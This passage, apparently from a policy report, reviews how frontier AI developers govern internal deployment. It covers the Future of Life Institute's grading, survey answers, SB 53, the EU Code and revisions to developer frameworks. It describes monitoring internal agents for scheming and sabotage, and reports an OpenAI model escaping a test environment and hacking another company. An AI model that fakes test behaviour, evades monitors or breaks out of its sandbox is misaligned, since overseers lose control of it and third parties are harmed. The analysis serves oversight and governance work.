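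OpenAI's fall from C+ to C was a drop of only 0.03 points. Two of the eight winter reviewers had left the panel and one new reviewer had joined, which could easily account for a difference that small. Some other scores changed enough to raise questions about the method. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then fell by more than half over the next seven months.

Existential Safety has been the weakest domain throughout. No company got above a D in either 2025 edition. In Summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

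### The indicator on internal monitoring

The institute addresses internal use mainly under its "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions" indicator, one of four in the Existential Safety domain. The other three cover a company's strategy for existential safety, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The monitoring indicator has been in the Index since at least Summer 2025.

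In assessing internal deployment, the Future of Life Institute looks for systems that would detect a misaligned model and stop it from doing harm. It wants plans tied to specific capability thresholds, published methods for testing the controls, and procedures for investigating a model that may be scheming. It doesn't count general statements about monitoring, wording that leaves action to the company's discretion, or research that a company hasn't said it will apply.

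The institute justifies the indicator partly on the grounds that internal deployment is usually the first time a highly capable model works on long tasks with some access to the outside world. If the model faked good behavior in tests, monitoring at this stage might be the first chance to detect this.

The indicator concerns misaligned models. Its definition doesn't cover theft, the build-up of power inside a company, or misuse by employees, although some of the evidence the institute collected does deal with employee misuse.

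The evidence on the nine companies in Summer 2026 ranged from a working system to nothing at all.

OpenAI had the most concrete entry. It uses an advanced reasoning model to monitor all its standard internal coding agents. The monitor reads each agent's full conversation history, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or break internal security rules. OpenAI had published an account of this system, so reviewers had more than a promise to consider. However, the account covers only coding agents in standard deployments and leaves out what happens when staff use a model in some other way.

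Anthropic had promised "eyes on everything" for internal AI development once its models reach its threshold for automated research. It would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The institute noted that Anthropic put some stricter measures forward only as recommendations for the whole industry, including enforcing usage rules against every employee, even the chief executive, and preventing unauthorised changes to models. Those two measures are especially important given the second threat Stix and colleagues describe, in which a company's leaders use AI to gain power.

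The institute also pointed out that Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. A model good at deception could corrupt the evidence used to assess it. OpenAI's monitoring has the same problem because it relies on one advanced model to watch others.

Google DeepMind ties its commitment to a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. If the company finds the remaining risk from a high-risk internal deployment unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Meta promises to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to send the authorities summaries "as appropriate", which lets Meta decide when to send them.

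The institute found no public plan from the other five companies. Z.ai did describe its internal safeguards in the survey.

The Anthropic entry on internal monitoring draws on the company's policy and one survey answer, and leaves out an important item, the 24-hour check described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card was published in April, and the institute was collecting evidence until June. It was probably the fullest public account of how a company had decided to deploy a model internally and what resulted. The reviewers who received the sheet may have known about the check anyway.

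### Three questions to the companies

The survey's "Internal Deployments" section has contained three questions in each of the last three editions. In Summer 2026, the institute began the section by distinguishing between two levels of internal access. "Broad deployment" means that many teams have the model for normal use, while "development access" means that only particular teams or projects have it, to test it or develop it further. A company can therefore give a small team access for testing without having to answer that it deployed the model broadly.

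The questions were:

1. If outsiders tested the model before its public release, "were these performed before or after broad internal deployment?" A company could also answer that some tests came first, specifically all those on scheming, situational awareness and cyberattacks.
2. "What level of safety testing does your company require for broad internal deployment" of frontier models? The choices ran from no formal requirements to the same effort as for external deployment.
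3. "Does your company require any of the following safeguards for broad internal deployments?" The list included filters against misuse, analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs.

The table shows which companies returned the survey in the last two editions and how they answered the three questions in Summer 2026. "None" means that the institute reported no answer from a company that returned the survey.

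| Company | Returned survey, Winter 2025 | Returned survey, Summer 2026 | 1. External tests before or after broad internal use? | 2. Testing required | 3. Safeguards required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | After | "Other"; names no required level | Refers to its previous answer |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | None | None | Depends on product, type of harm and use |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | None | None | None |
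| Meta | No | Yes | Before | None | None |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Not applicable, as it commissioned no external tests | Formal, but less strict than for external deployment | Misuse filters, logs kept at least 30 days, analysis of all interactions, live monitoring |
| xAI | Yes | No | No response | No response | No response |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No response | No response | No response |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No response | No response | No response |
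| Mistral | Not graded | No | No response | No response | No response |

Participation in the survey has changed. OpenAI also completed the Summer 2025 survey. xAI took part in every edition before 2026, then stopped. Meta joined in 2026, after the institute urged it to in the winter edition. Google DeepMind gave detailed survey answers on external testing, including how long testers had access, but the institute reports nothing from it on internal deployment.

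Z.ai gave the most complete answers, although it has no published safety framework. It claimed four of the listed safeguards, including live monitoring. It didn't claim to restrict staff access to model versions without the usual refusals, which would be the most relevant safeguard against employee misuse. It also admitted its internal requirements are less strict than its external ones. These answers don't show how well the safeguards work, but an auditor could check them.

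OpenAI gave the longest answer to the second question but did not state what testing it requires. It explained why it had begun to treat internal deployment as a risk once a model reaches its "High" level in cybersecurity. Its reasoning was that a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research might lack the skill to succeed, and strong hacking ability would give it that skill. OpenAI said it was therefore speeding up work on evaluations, safeguards and procedures.

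The institute also quotes OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment at this level, which confirms a reading Stein-Perlman had been unsure of. His objection that a "High" rating in AI self-improvement should trigger the same safeguards still holds, because a model that writes research code could sabotage the research by writing subtly bad code, without breaking into anything.

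### The finding about OpenAI

In its Summer 2026 findings, the Future of Life Institute concluded that risks from internal deployment "remain under-examined". It said OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and that those tests finished only after a period of broad use by staff. The institute therefore called that period "largely unassessed" and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

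The institute's own evidence contradicts the first part of this. Meta answered the same question, and said its external tests finished before broad internal deployment. The institute recorded this in both the survey results and its grading sheet for Risk Assessment, but the summary omits it, apparently by oversight. Two companies had therefore disclosed whether external testing or internal deployment came first, and they had done the two in opposite orders. The mistake matters because Meta's answer is the best available response to the claim that testing first is impractical. If Meta's account is accurate, at least one large developer has done it.

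The second part goes further than OpenAI's answer, because the question was only about tests by outsiders. OpenAI's own staff might have tested the model, GPT-5.5, thoroughly before giving it to their colleagues, or not at all. OpenAI could have settled this in its answer to the second question but didn't. Some outside tests may also have begun before broad internal use, since OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model and reported only that the tests were *completed* afterwards.

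The advice is still sound. METR had asked for the same thing more than a year earlier, and the argument for it doesn't depend on what OpenAI did with one model. OpenAI reported in the survey that the longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks. If the testers worked at the same time, waiting for them all to finish might have delayed broad internal use by about three weeks. That is a significant delay for a company in a race, and much longer than Anthropic's 24-hour pause. But a company could shorten it by asking for the tests on scheming and cyberattacks first, a compromise the survey lists as an option.

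The index may also discourage disclosure. OpenAI answered plainly about the order of events and received a public recommendation to change its practice, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't disclose the order and received no recommendation about it. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that not answering is safer. It isn't clear that answering lowered OpenAI's grades, since it led the Risk Assessment domain in the same edition and reviewers praised the breadth of its testing. The institute could reduce the problem by making the same recommendation to every company that doesn't answer.

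### Evidence elsewhere in the Index

Two other parts of the Index bear on internal use, although the institute files them under different headings.

The survey asks whether a company has a written policy of telling the authorities when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, "even if the model will not be released". OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches one of its critical thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This wording is not a firm commitment, but Google DeepMind's policy at least covers the situation. The institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities.

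The Index also covers whistleblowing. When only staff use a model, they may be the only people who can see the company break its rules. The institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, based partly on international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The other five companies averaged 1.0 or less.

The individual items in this list are more informative than the averages. Anthropic scored 10 for a system that lets an anonymous employee exchange messages with investigators, while OpenAI, Google and Meta scored 0. For a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, OpenAI and Google scored 10, while Anthropic and Meta scored 0. An employee who saw a chief executive misuse an unreleased model would need both channels. A zero can also mean the institute found no information, so it doesn't prove a company lacks the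 measure.

### How much internal use affects the overall grade

An overall grade of C+ rather than D is little evidence that a company handles its internal models better. Internal monitoring is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers gave the four indicators equal weight, it would account for 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of the overall grade, or about 4%.

With equal weights, raising a company's grade for internal monitoring from F to A would add 4.0 ÷ 4 = 1.0 to its Existential Safety score and 1.0 ÷ 6 = 0.17 to its overall score. In Summer 2026, OpenAI's overall score was 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic's was 0.38 higher than OpenAI's, so this increase would not have closed either gap.

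The true weight of internal monitoring could be higher or lower, since reviewers choose their own weights. It could range from zero, if every reviewer in the domain ignored it, to a sixth of the overall grade (about 17%), if they all considered nothing else. By comparison, scheming prevention made up 21% of a company's score on AI Lab Watch.

The real figure seems to be nearer the bottom of this range. The institute gives reviewers a description of each letter grade in the Existential Safety domain. These descriptions cover strategy, alignment research and safeguards in general, but none mentions internal use. The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better than the rest because of their record of safety research and their support for outside researchers, which are two of the other indicators. It counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google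 DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, compared with nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the remaining companies.

Z.ai's results show that a company's overall grade indicates little about how it handles internal deployment. The institute listed Z.ai's measures against threats from internal deployment among the company's achievements, but Z.ai failed both Existential Safety and Risk Assessment and received a D- overall. Mistral, which disclosed no internal safeguards, also received an F for Existential Safety. An F covers any score below 0.7, so the panel may have given Z.ai some credit that the letter grade doesn't show.

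### Weaknesses in the evidence

The survey does not properly cover models that a company never releases. Its questions about external testing concern the company's most capable *publicly deployed* model, and the first question on internal deployment refers back to those tests. A company could keep a far more capable model in-house for a year, with no outside tests, and still truthfully answer "before" to that question. The report already shows this gap. Its grading sheet for Risk Assessment covers Claude Opus 4.7, although the institute elsewhere describes Mythos as Anthropic's strongest model.

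The institute has no way to check what companies tell it. It says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. The problem is especially serious for internal safeguards, because outsiders can test a public chatbot's filters but not, for example, Z.ai's internal logging. The institute also acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, the same difficulty Stein-Perlman had with his scores for scheming.

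The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only averages and selected comments, so readers can't see how the panel reached its grades. Confidentiality may help reviewers speak frankly about powerful companies, some of which fund research in their field. But a D+ for Existential Safety could mean that every reviewer thought the company weak, or that one gave it an A and two failed it. Readers also can't tell whether any reviewer considered internal monitoring. SaferAI publishes a reason for every mark, which makes its ratings much easier to challenge.

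The Summer 2026 report has other slips besides those about OpenAI's grade and Meta's answer. In its summary, the institute says that no company exceeded a C- in Existential Safety, although the highest grade was a D+. It also lists promising efforts by four companies, including Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, and says that panellists judged them "entirely inadequate". In the fuller discussion, one reviewer used that phrase about Anthropic's plan, which the reviewer also called sensible. Someone who read only the summary would think the panel had specifically rejected Google DeepMind's commitments.

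None of these errors affects the underlying evidence, which the institute publishes at length. For questions about internal use, the grading sheets and survey answers are much more reliable than the grades or the summary. They show, for example, that OpenAI monitors its coding agents and that Google DeepMind didn't say when its outside tests took place, neither of which a reader could learn from a grade of C.

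The institute could make the Index more useful on internal deployment without changing its method much. It already publishes scores for 29 features of a whistleblowing policy and could do the same for the safeguards listed in its third question. It could also ask each company about the most capable model its staff use, whether or not the public has access to it.

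## Reviews that measure frameworks against standards and law

Some reviewers now compare developers' safety frameworks with legal duties, or with the formal standards that other industries use to manage risk. Since January 2026, a large developer that leaves internal use out of its framework may be breaking the law. California's SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the subject, and so does the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet the EU AI Act. A company also risks a worse grade from the Future of Life Institute if the institute finds no public plan for monitoring the company's internal models.

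### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its rules on frameworks apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law itself, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics on which these developers must describe their approach. Three of them bear directly on internal use:

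- how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight
- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it protects unreleased model weights from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders

The developer must also follow its framework, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Even if no one is injured, it must report a model that deceives it to undermine its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

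The law requires developers to describe their approach. It doesn't prescribe a test or require staff to wait for one. Some summaries overstate this duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the framework must explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the framework must assess the risk from internal use. Under the text, the framework has to describe how the company judges its safeguards and assesses this risk, while the results of the assessments go into other documents.

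Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model to customers, but not for a model it keeps inside the company, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. California's Office of Emergency Services receives its summaries confidentially. It must limit access to staff who need the information, and it doesn't have to release the summaries under the state's public records law.

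An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internally used models, but this requirement was removed late. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Outside reviewers can therefore read how a company says it assesses internal use, but not the results.

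The law also leaves out some of the dangers of internal use. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

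This definition would cover an employee who used an unrestricted internal model to design a biological weapon, but it might not cover one who closely directed the same model in a cyberattack, because a person would be supervising the model. The second threat in Apollo's report, a company that quietly uses AI to gain economic and political power, would count only if it led to one of the listed incidents.

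### What the EU Code requires

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code of Practice was published. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for companies to comply for models released before August 2025.

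A company that signs this chapter must write a framework covering all models "being developed, on the market and/or being used", according to the law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. That includes models used only by the company's staff. The chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories also commit to deciding whether to keep developing, selling or using a model based on whether its risks are acceptable.

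The most demanding duties still depend on release. Kennedys says the company should complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market, and Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report on the model's abilities and test results is due only at that stage. If staff start using a model in early March and customers get it at the end of April, its developer should evaluate it along the way but could finish the full assessment as late as the eighth week of internal use.

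The chapter applies to models, not to the AI systems that companies build from them. Its triggers for new evaluations partly make up for this, since they include changes in what a model is allowed to do.

### How the question changed for reviewers

Before these rules, a reviewer who found nothing about internal use in a framework could say only that the company should have addressed it. GovAI left graders to decide how much such an omission mattered, and SaferAI had no criterion for it. Reviewers can now identify the relevant duty, check whether it applies to the company, and assess whether a particular passage meets it. METR's December 2025 comparison made this easier by placing passages from the frameworks next to the legal texts.

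Legal compliance is a lower standard than good practice. Suppose a framework said, "Before staff make extensive use of a model, their manager reviews our risk assessment and decides whether the safeguards seem adequate." SB 53 requires frameworks to describe an approach to this decision, and that sentence describes one, although few safety researchers would be happy with it. Graders using GovAI's rubric could mark it down for credibility, but someone checking compliance might have to pass it. SB 53 also doesn't require a framework from developers with revenue below $500 million, however capable their internal models are.

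The change also means that reviewers must interpret statutes as well as understand AI risk, because their conclusions may depend on what "extensively" or "internal use" means in a statute. Kwon and Casper focus on problems of this kind.

### Four legal regimes and three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined whether the rules would let a company use a powerful model internally without effective oversight. They compared the EU AI Act and its Code, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA). All four had the same three gaps: unclear scope, checks that don't suit constantly changing systems, and regulators who lack information. The table summarises their comparison, but SB 53's reporting schedule comes from the law itself.

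| Regime | Does it cover internal use? | How does it deal with changing systems? | What do regulators learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use, except for purely scientific research | Reassessment after a material change, but the developer judges what is material | A high-level framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only for models on the market |
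| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; yearly review of the framework | Confidential summaries without the underlying data; incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term; only for models with a link to New York | Regular summaries and yearly review | Similar summaries; a register of developers; incidents within 72 hours |
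| AIREA (proposed) | In principle, but it can block only external deployment | Yearly updates to Congress; treats deployment as a single event | Code, data and model weights on request, if regulators know whom to ask |

The reviewers give the word "extensively" as an example of unclear scope. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies whether it refers to how long staff use a model, how heavily they use it, or how much the company relies on its work. A company might have ten researchers running thousands of AI agents day and night, or three thousand employees who occasionally ask a chatbot for help. A lawyer could argue for or against calling either case extensive.

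The word "extensively" matters less in SB 53 than Kwon and Casper suggest. It appears only in the duty to describe how a company reviews safeguards when deciding to use a model internally. The separate duty to describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use has no such limit. A company that doesn't consider its internal use extensive may have an argument for skipping the review, but it still needs a process for assessing the risk.

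It is less clear whether "internal use" includes testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for certain serious incidents, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request doesn't prove that the existing law excludes testing, but a framework whose safeguards begin only when ordinary staff use begins would start too late for an incident like this one.

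Kwon and Casper illustrate the second gap with a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more than the assessment showed. If each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company may not have to disclose anything until its next periodic summary.

A framework can largely close this gap by counting changes cumulatively, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did when it called for a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements. SB 53 makes this easy to review because it requires the framework to describe how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. A reviewer can check whether that description refers to the latest change or to all changes since the last assessment.

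The paper's example of the third gap is AIREA, a proposal that would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Officials would first have to know that the company had a powerful internal model, and the company might be their only source for that information. New York requires large developers to register, but registration doesn't identify the models they use.

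Registration probably adds little for the best-known companies, since regulators can find OpenAI or Google without a register. The lack of information about particular systems is a much more serious problem. In California, companies choose what to include in the summaries they give officials, and the summaries lack the test data needed to check them.

The paper's conclusion about Europe is less certain because Kwon and Casper rely on Pistillo's reading of the AI Act, and Apollo itself calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question.

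### Possible repairs and their costs

Kwon and Casper set out several ways to close the gaps without choosing among them. One is to base duties on what a system does, regardless of what the company calls it. A model might need an assessment once the company relies on its work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This approach fits the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of how it uses the model.

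Another option is a mechanical limit, such as a cap on the total computing power a company may use to run a model before completing its assessment. A limit like this is easier to verify and harder to evade. In the example of the ten researchers, it would count the thousands of agents that a head count would miss. But it would miss a small, dangerous job, such as a single session in which a model rewrites the software that monitors it. The two approaches fail in different cases, so a rule could use both and apply whichever comes first.

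They suggest keeping continuous records of modifications, tests and incidents for systems that change continually, which inspectors could examine, and giving regulators the data behind California's risk summaries. Both would take companies time and require officials with enough technical knowledge to understand the material. Trade secrets aren't a decisive objection, because banking, nuclear power and medicine have all developed ways for regulators to check confidential information.

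The proposed penalties include fines that grow with a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on external deployment until the company shows that its internal use complies. The ban would put pressure on a company that depends on customers but would have little effect on one that intended to keep its best model for itself, which is the case that most worries Stix and colleagues.

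### What risk management standards add

The first topic SB 53 lists is how a developer incorporates national and international standards into its framework, which gives practical importance to an October 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. It describes differences without scoring the frameworks, and its recommendations are for people writing future standards for frontier AI.

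Ziosi and colleagues discuss internal deployment when considering how to judge whether a risk is significant. Under the standards, an organisation first describes what a product is for and where people will use it, then assesses the risks in those circumstances. This is difficult for developers of general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues suggest it may be feasible for internal deployments, where the company knows the setting, and they cite Apollo's report for the view that such deployments can themselves create severe risks.

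This suggestion is useful, but it isn't a finding about what any of the five frameworks contains. A developer can't list everything its customers will do with a model, but it can specify which of its own teams will use the model, what code the model may change, and whether the model may start training runs. A framework could require this description before each internal deployment and set safeguards to match.

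Kwon and Casper are less optimistic that a company can define the setting. They argue that an internal system can call on other AI systems and alter the code they depend on, until it is hard to say where the system begins and ends. Both views can be right, since the company should know who has access on the first day, but a description from that day may be badly out of date two months later. The framework would therefore need a rule for updating it.

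The standards also define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for example, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers' thresholds usually describe what a model can do and leave the likelihood of harm implicit. This is a particular weakness for internal use, because new permissions can make a model more dangerous without changing its abilities.

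One rule in the medical standard would work well for AI. A manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically examine how the differences could affect hazards. AI developers also rely on earlier assessments of comparable models, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether they examine the differences in this way. Under such a rule, a company could not assume that test results for the public version of a model also hold for an internal version with more tools and no content filters.

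The Oxford memo isn't wholly independent of SaferAI's ratings. Three of its authors, including Siméon Campos, worked at SaferAI, and both the memo and the ratings draw on the methods of older industries. Their agreement that frameworks are weak on estimating risk is therefore unsurprising and shouldn't count as two separate findings. The memo is also a year old, and several of the five companies have revised their frameworks since.

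### Carnegie's argument for trust with verification

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53 and similar laws, on 10 November 2026. Scott Singer was the lead writer, and the writing group included Marta Ziosi, who also worked on the Oxford memo. The report's summary covers how the law should work as a whole, including how detailed it should require frameworks to be. It does not include a finding on how well published frameworks cover internal use.

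Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for good evidence, harm may occur before they act. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons, and government bodies check the claims.

The summary recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Such automation would probably begin with companies using AI internally. The present law is limited here, because a company could automate its research without creating a "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, at least until something went wrong.

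The Carnegie writers say that SB 53's approach empowers government bodies to verify industry claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), says that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text fits the second description better, because it gives the state reports and the power to sue but no routine inspections and no general right to see test data. Carnegie's own call for stronger evaluation also suggests that a way to verify claims still needs to be built.

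The people who worked on the report know the subject unusually well, but some have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They don't discredit its argument, but they are relevant to its recommendation to trust companies to design their own practices.

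### A vague passage beside the law

A compliance review compares what a framework covers with what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers internal deployment only "in some cases" and only for the risk of a model getting round oversight. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" that risk. The word "including" makes it one example among others, so the law requires more than the framework covers.

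For example, the passage wouldn't apply if an employee got expert help with a biological weapon from an obedient internal model, even though the danger would fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk. On this reading, the passage meets the part of the duty that the law explicitly mentions and leaves the rest to be covered elsewhere.

OpenAI may still be complying with the law, since SB 53 defines a framework as a set of documented protocols and OpenAI may cover employee misuse in another document. The phrase "in some cases" also makes the passage hard to check, because an outsider would need to know which cases count to tell whether OpenAI covered them.

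The next table shows how the law applies to two invented sentences. The first is the discretionary promise used earlier as an example of vague wording, and the second is a slightly more careful version that a company lawyer might write.

| What SB 53 requires | "We may consider additional testing of models in internal use, as appropriate." | "We assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including circumvention of oversight, and manage them as appropriate." |
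| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use | Probably fails, as it omits managing the risk and evasion of oversight | Arguable, as it mentions every part but barely explains how |
| Describe the review before extensive internal use | Fails | Fails |
| Send summaries of any assessments | Nothing to send if the company never assesses the risk | Summaries due for the assessments it makes |
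| Follow its own framework | Almost impossible to break | Broken if the company makes no assessments |

The change from "may consider" to "we assess" matters because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer carries out its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A statement that a company "may consider" testing is true whether or not it tests, but a company that says it assesses these risks and never does could also violate this prohibition.

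A firm promise might read, "Before more than 50 employees use a new model, we will test it for the dangerous abilities listed below, and our safety committee will decide in writing whether the safeguards are adequate." This wording resolves the question about the review and gives an investigator something to look for. If 60 employees used the model a day before the committee met, the company would have broken its promise and could face a fine.

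SB 53 also penalises developers that fail to publish a compliant framework, so the attorney general could still pursue the company that wrote "may consider" by arguing that a single hedged sentence doesn't describe an approach. The law doesn't specify how much detail it requires, so it is unclear whether this argument would succeed.

A smaller problem is that Meta promises to send the authorities summaries "as appropriate," while SB 53 requires a regular schedule. A developer that sets its own schedule must give it to the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Meta may well have done that, but readers can't tell from its public wording when the summaries are due.

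### The case for flexible wording

Companies have legitimate reasons for flexible language. If a framework named a particular test for hacking ability, the test might be obsolete within months, and the company would then have to run it anyway or break its own rule. The Carnegie writers make a similar point about governments that fix their rules too soon. Publishing exact details of internal safeguards could also help an attacker, which is why SB 53 lets developers redact some information if they explain the redaction.

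A research exemption is also hard to define. Researchers often test a model by giving it real work, so the same session can be both an experiment and part of the company's business. Kwon and Casper accept that too narrow an exemption would burden legitimate experiments, while too broad an exemption would be easy to exploit. Words such as "extensively" leave room for judgement in difficult cases.

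These are good arguments for flexibility about how a company tests its models, but much weaker ones for flexibility about whether it tests them or whether staff can start using them before testing. A company can promise to have a test result before a certain number of employees have access, and still replace the test when a better one appears. It can also publish who makes the decision and when, while keeping the details of its security confidential.

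One provision of the EU Code is flexible but not optional. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The requirement changes as methods improve, but an outsider can compare one company's practice with the best available elsewhere. This comparison is harder for internal safeguards because companies publish so little about them.

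Independent auditors could see some of what the public can't. California has recently passed two laws to support them, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors. But an auditor still needs a specific promise to check. An auditor with full access to a company's records could establish that the company never tested a model before staff used it, but not that this broke a promise to test "as appropriate".

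A state could avoid the problem by writing the rule itself. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that California set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. If these proposals became law, a company's choice between "may" and "will" would matter less, because the state would have set the minimum. Lawmakers would then have to decide when testing ends and internal use begins, which most companies' frameworks don't specify.

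## Whether developers changed their texts in response

Since early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have each written new text about internal use, which reviewers had been asking for. Over the same period, California and the EU made it a legal duty to address internal use, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems, so a revision that followed a review may have had little or nothing to do with it.

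### What changed and when

Google DeepMind's revisions are the easiest to follow because the company lists every version of its framework with its date. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve a safety case before "general availability deployment", meaning release to the public (Google DeepMind, February 2025). Version 3.0 added an approval rule for some internal deployments (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025), and version 3.1 changed which internal deployments the rule covers (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

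METR, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute quote or describe the wording of Anthropic's, Meta's and xAI's frameworks before and after the changes. The source for OpenAI's latest change is its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which is about its practice and is not a new version of its framework.

| Developer and date | Earlier position | New position | Most recent reviews by then |
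| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Deployment meant release "for external impact" | Tests also cover "significant agents deployed only internally" | METR's essay (January 2025) |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside testers would examine safeguards | xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted documents | Apollo's report (April 2025), Summer 2025 Index (July) |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | Approval before "general availability deployment" | Approval also before "large scale internal deployments" of models at research thresholds | Apollo's report (April 2025), Summer 2025 Index (July) |
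| Anthropic, February 2026 | Training pauses if the required security isn't ready | Anthropic considers a pause, depending on competitors | METR's comparison and Winter 2025 Index (December 2025) |
| Meta, between December 2025 and June 2026 | Only a core research team has access to "High" risk models | Adds regular assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, with summaries to the authorities "as appropriate" | METR's comparison and Winter 2025 Index (December 2025) |
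| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | Approval before "large scale internal deployments" | Approval before "high-risk internal deployments", defined by what staff use the model for | METR's comparison and Winter 2025 Index (December 2025) |
| OpenAI, 18 November 2026 | An AI monitor watches standard internal coding agents | Safety review before internal deployment; monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools | Summer 2026 Index (July), Guidelight's grades (August) |

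xAI's change concerns outsiders' access, but it bears on internal use because outside testers are among the few people who might examine a model before the public has it. Meta's date is a range because METR was still quoting the first version of Meta's framework in December 2025, and the institute had the newer wording by the time it stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

### Four tests of influence

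Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. *Credit.* The developer names the review as a reason for the change.
2. *Match.* The new text does what the review recommended.
3. *Timing.* The review came out early enough to affect the text.
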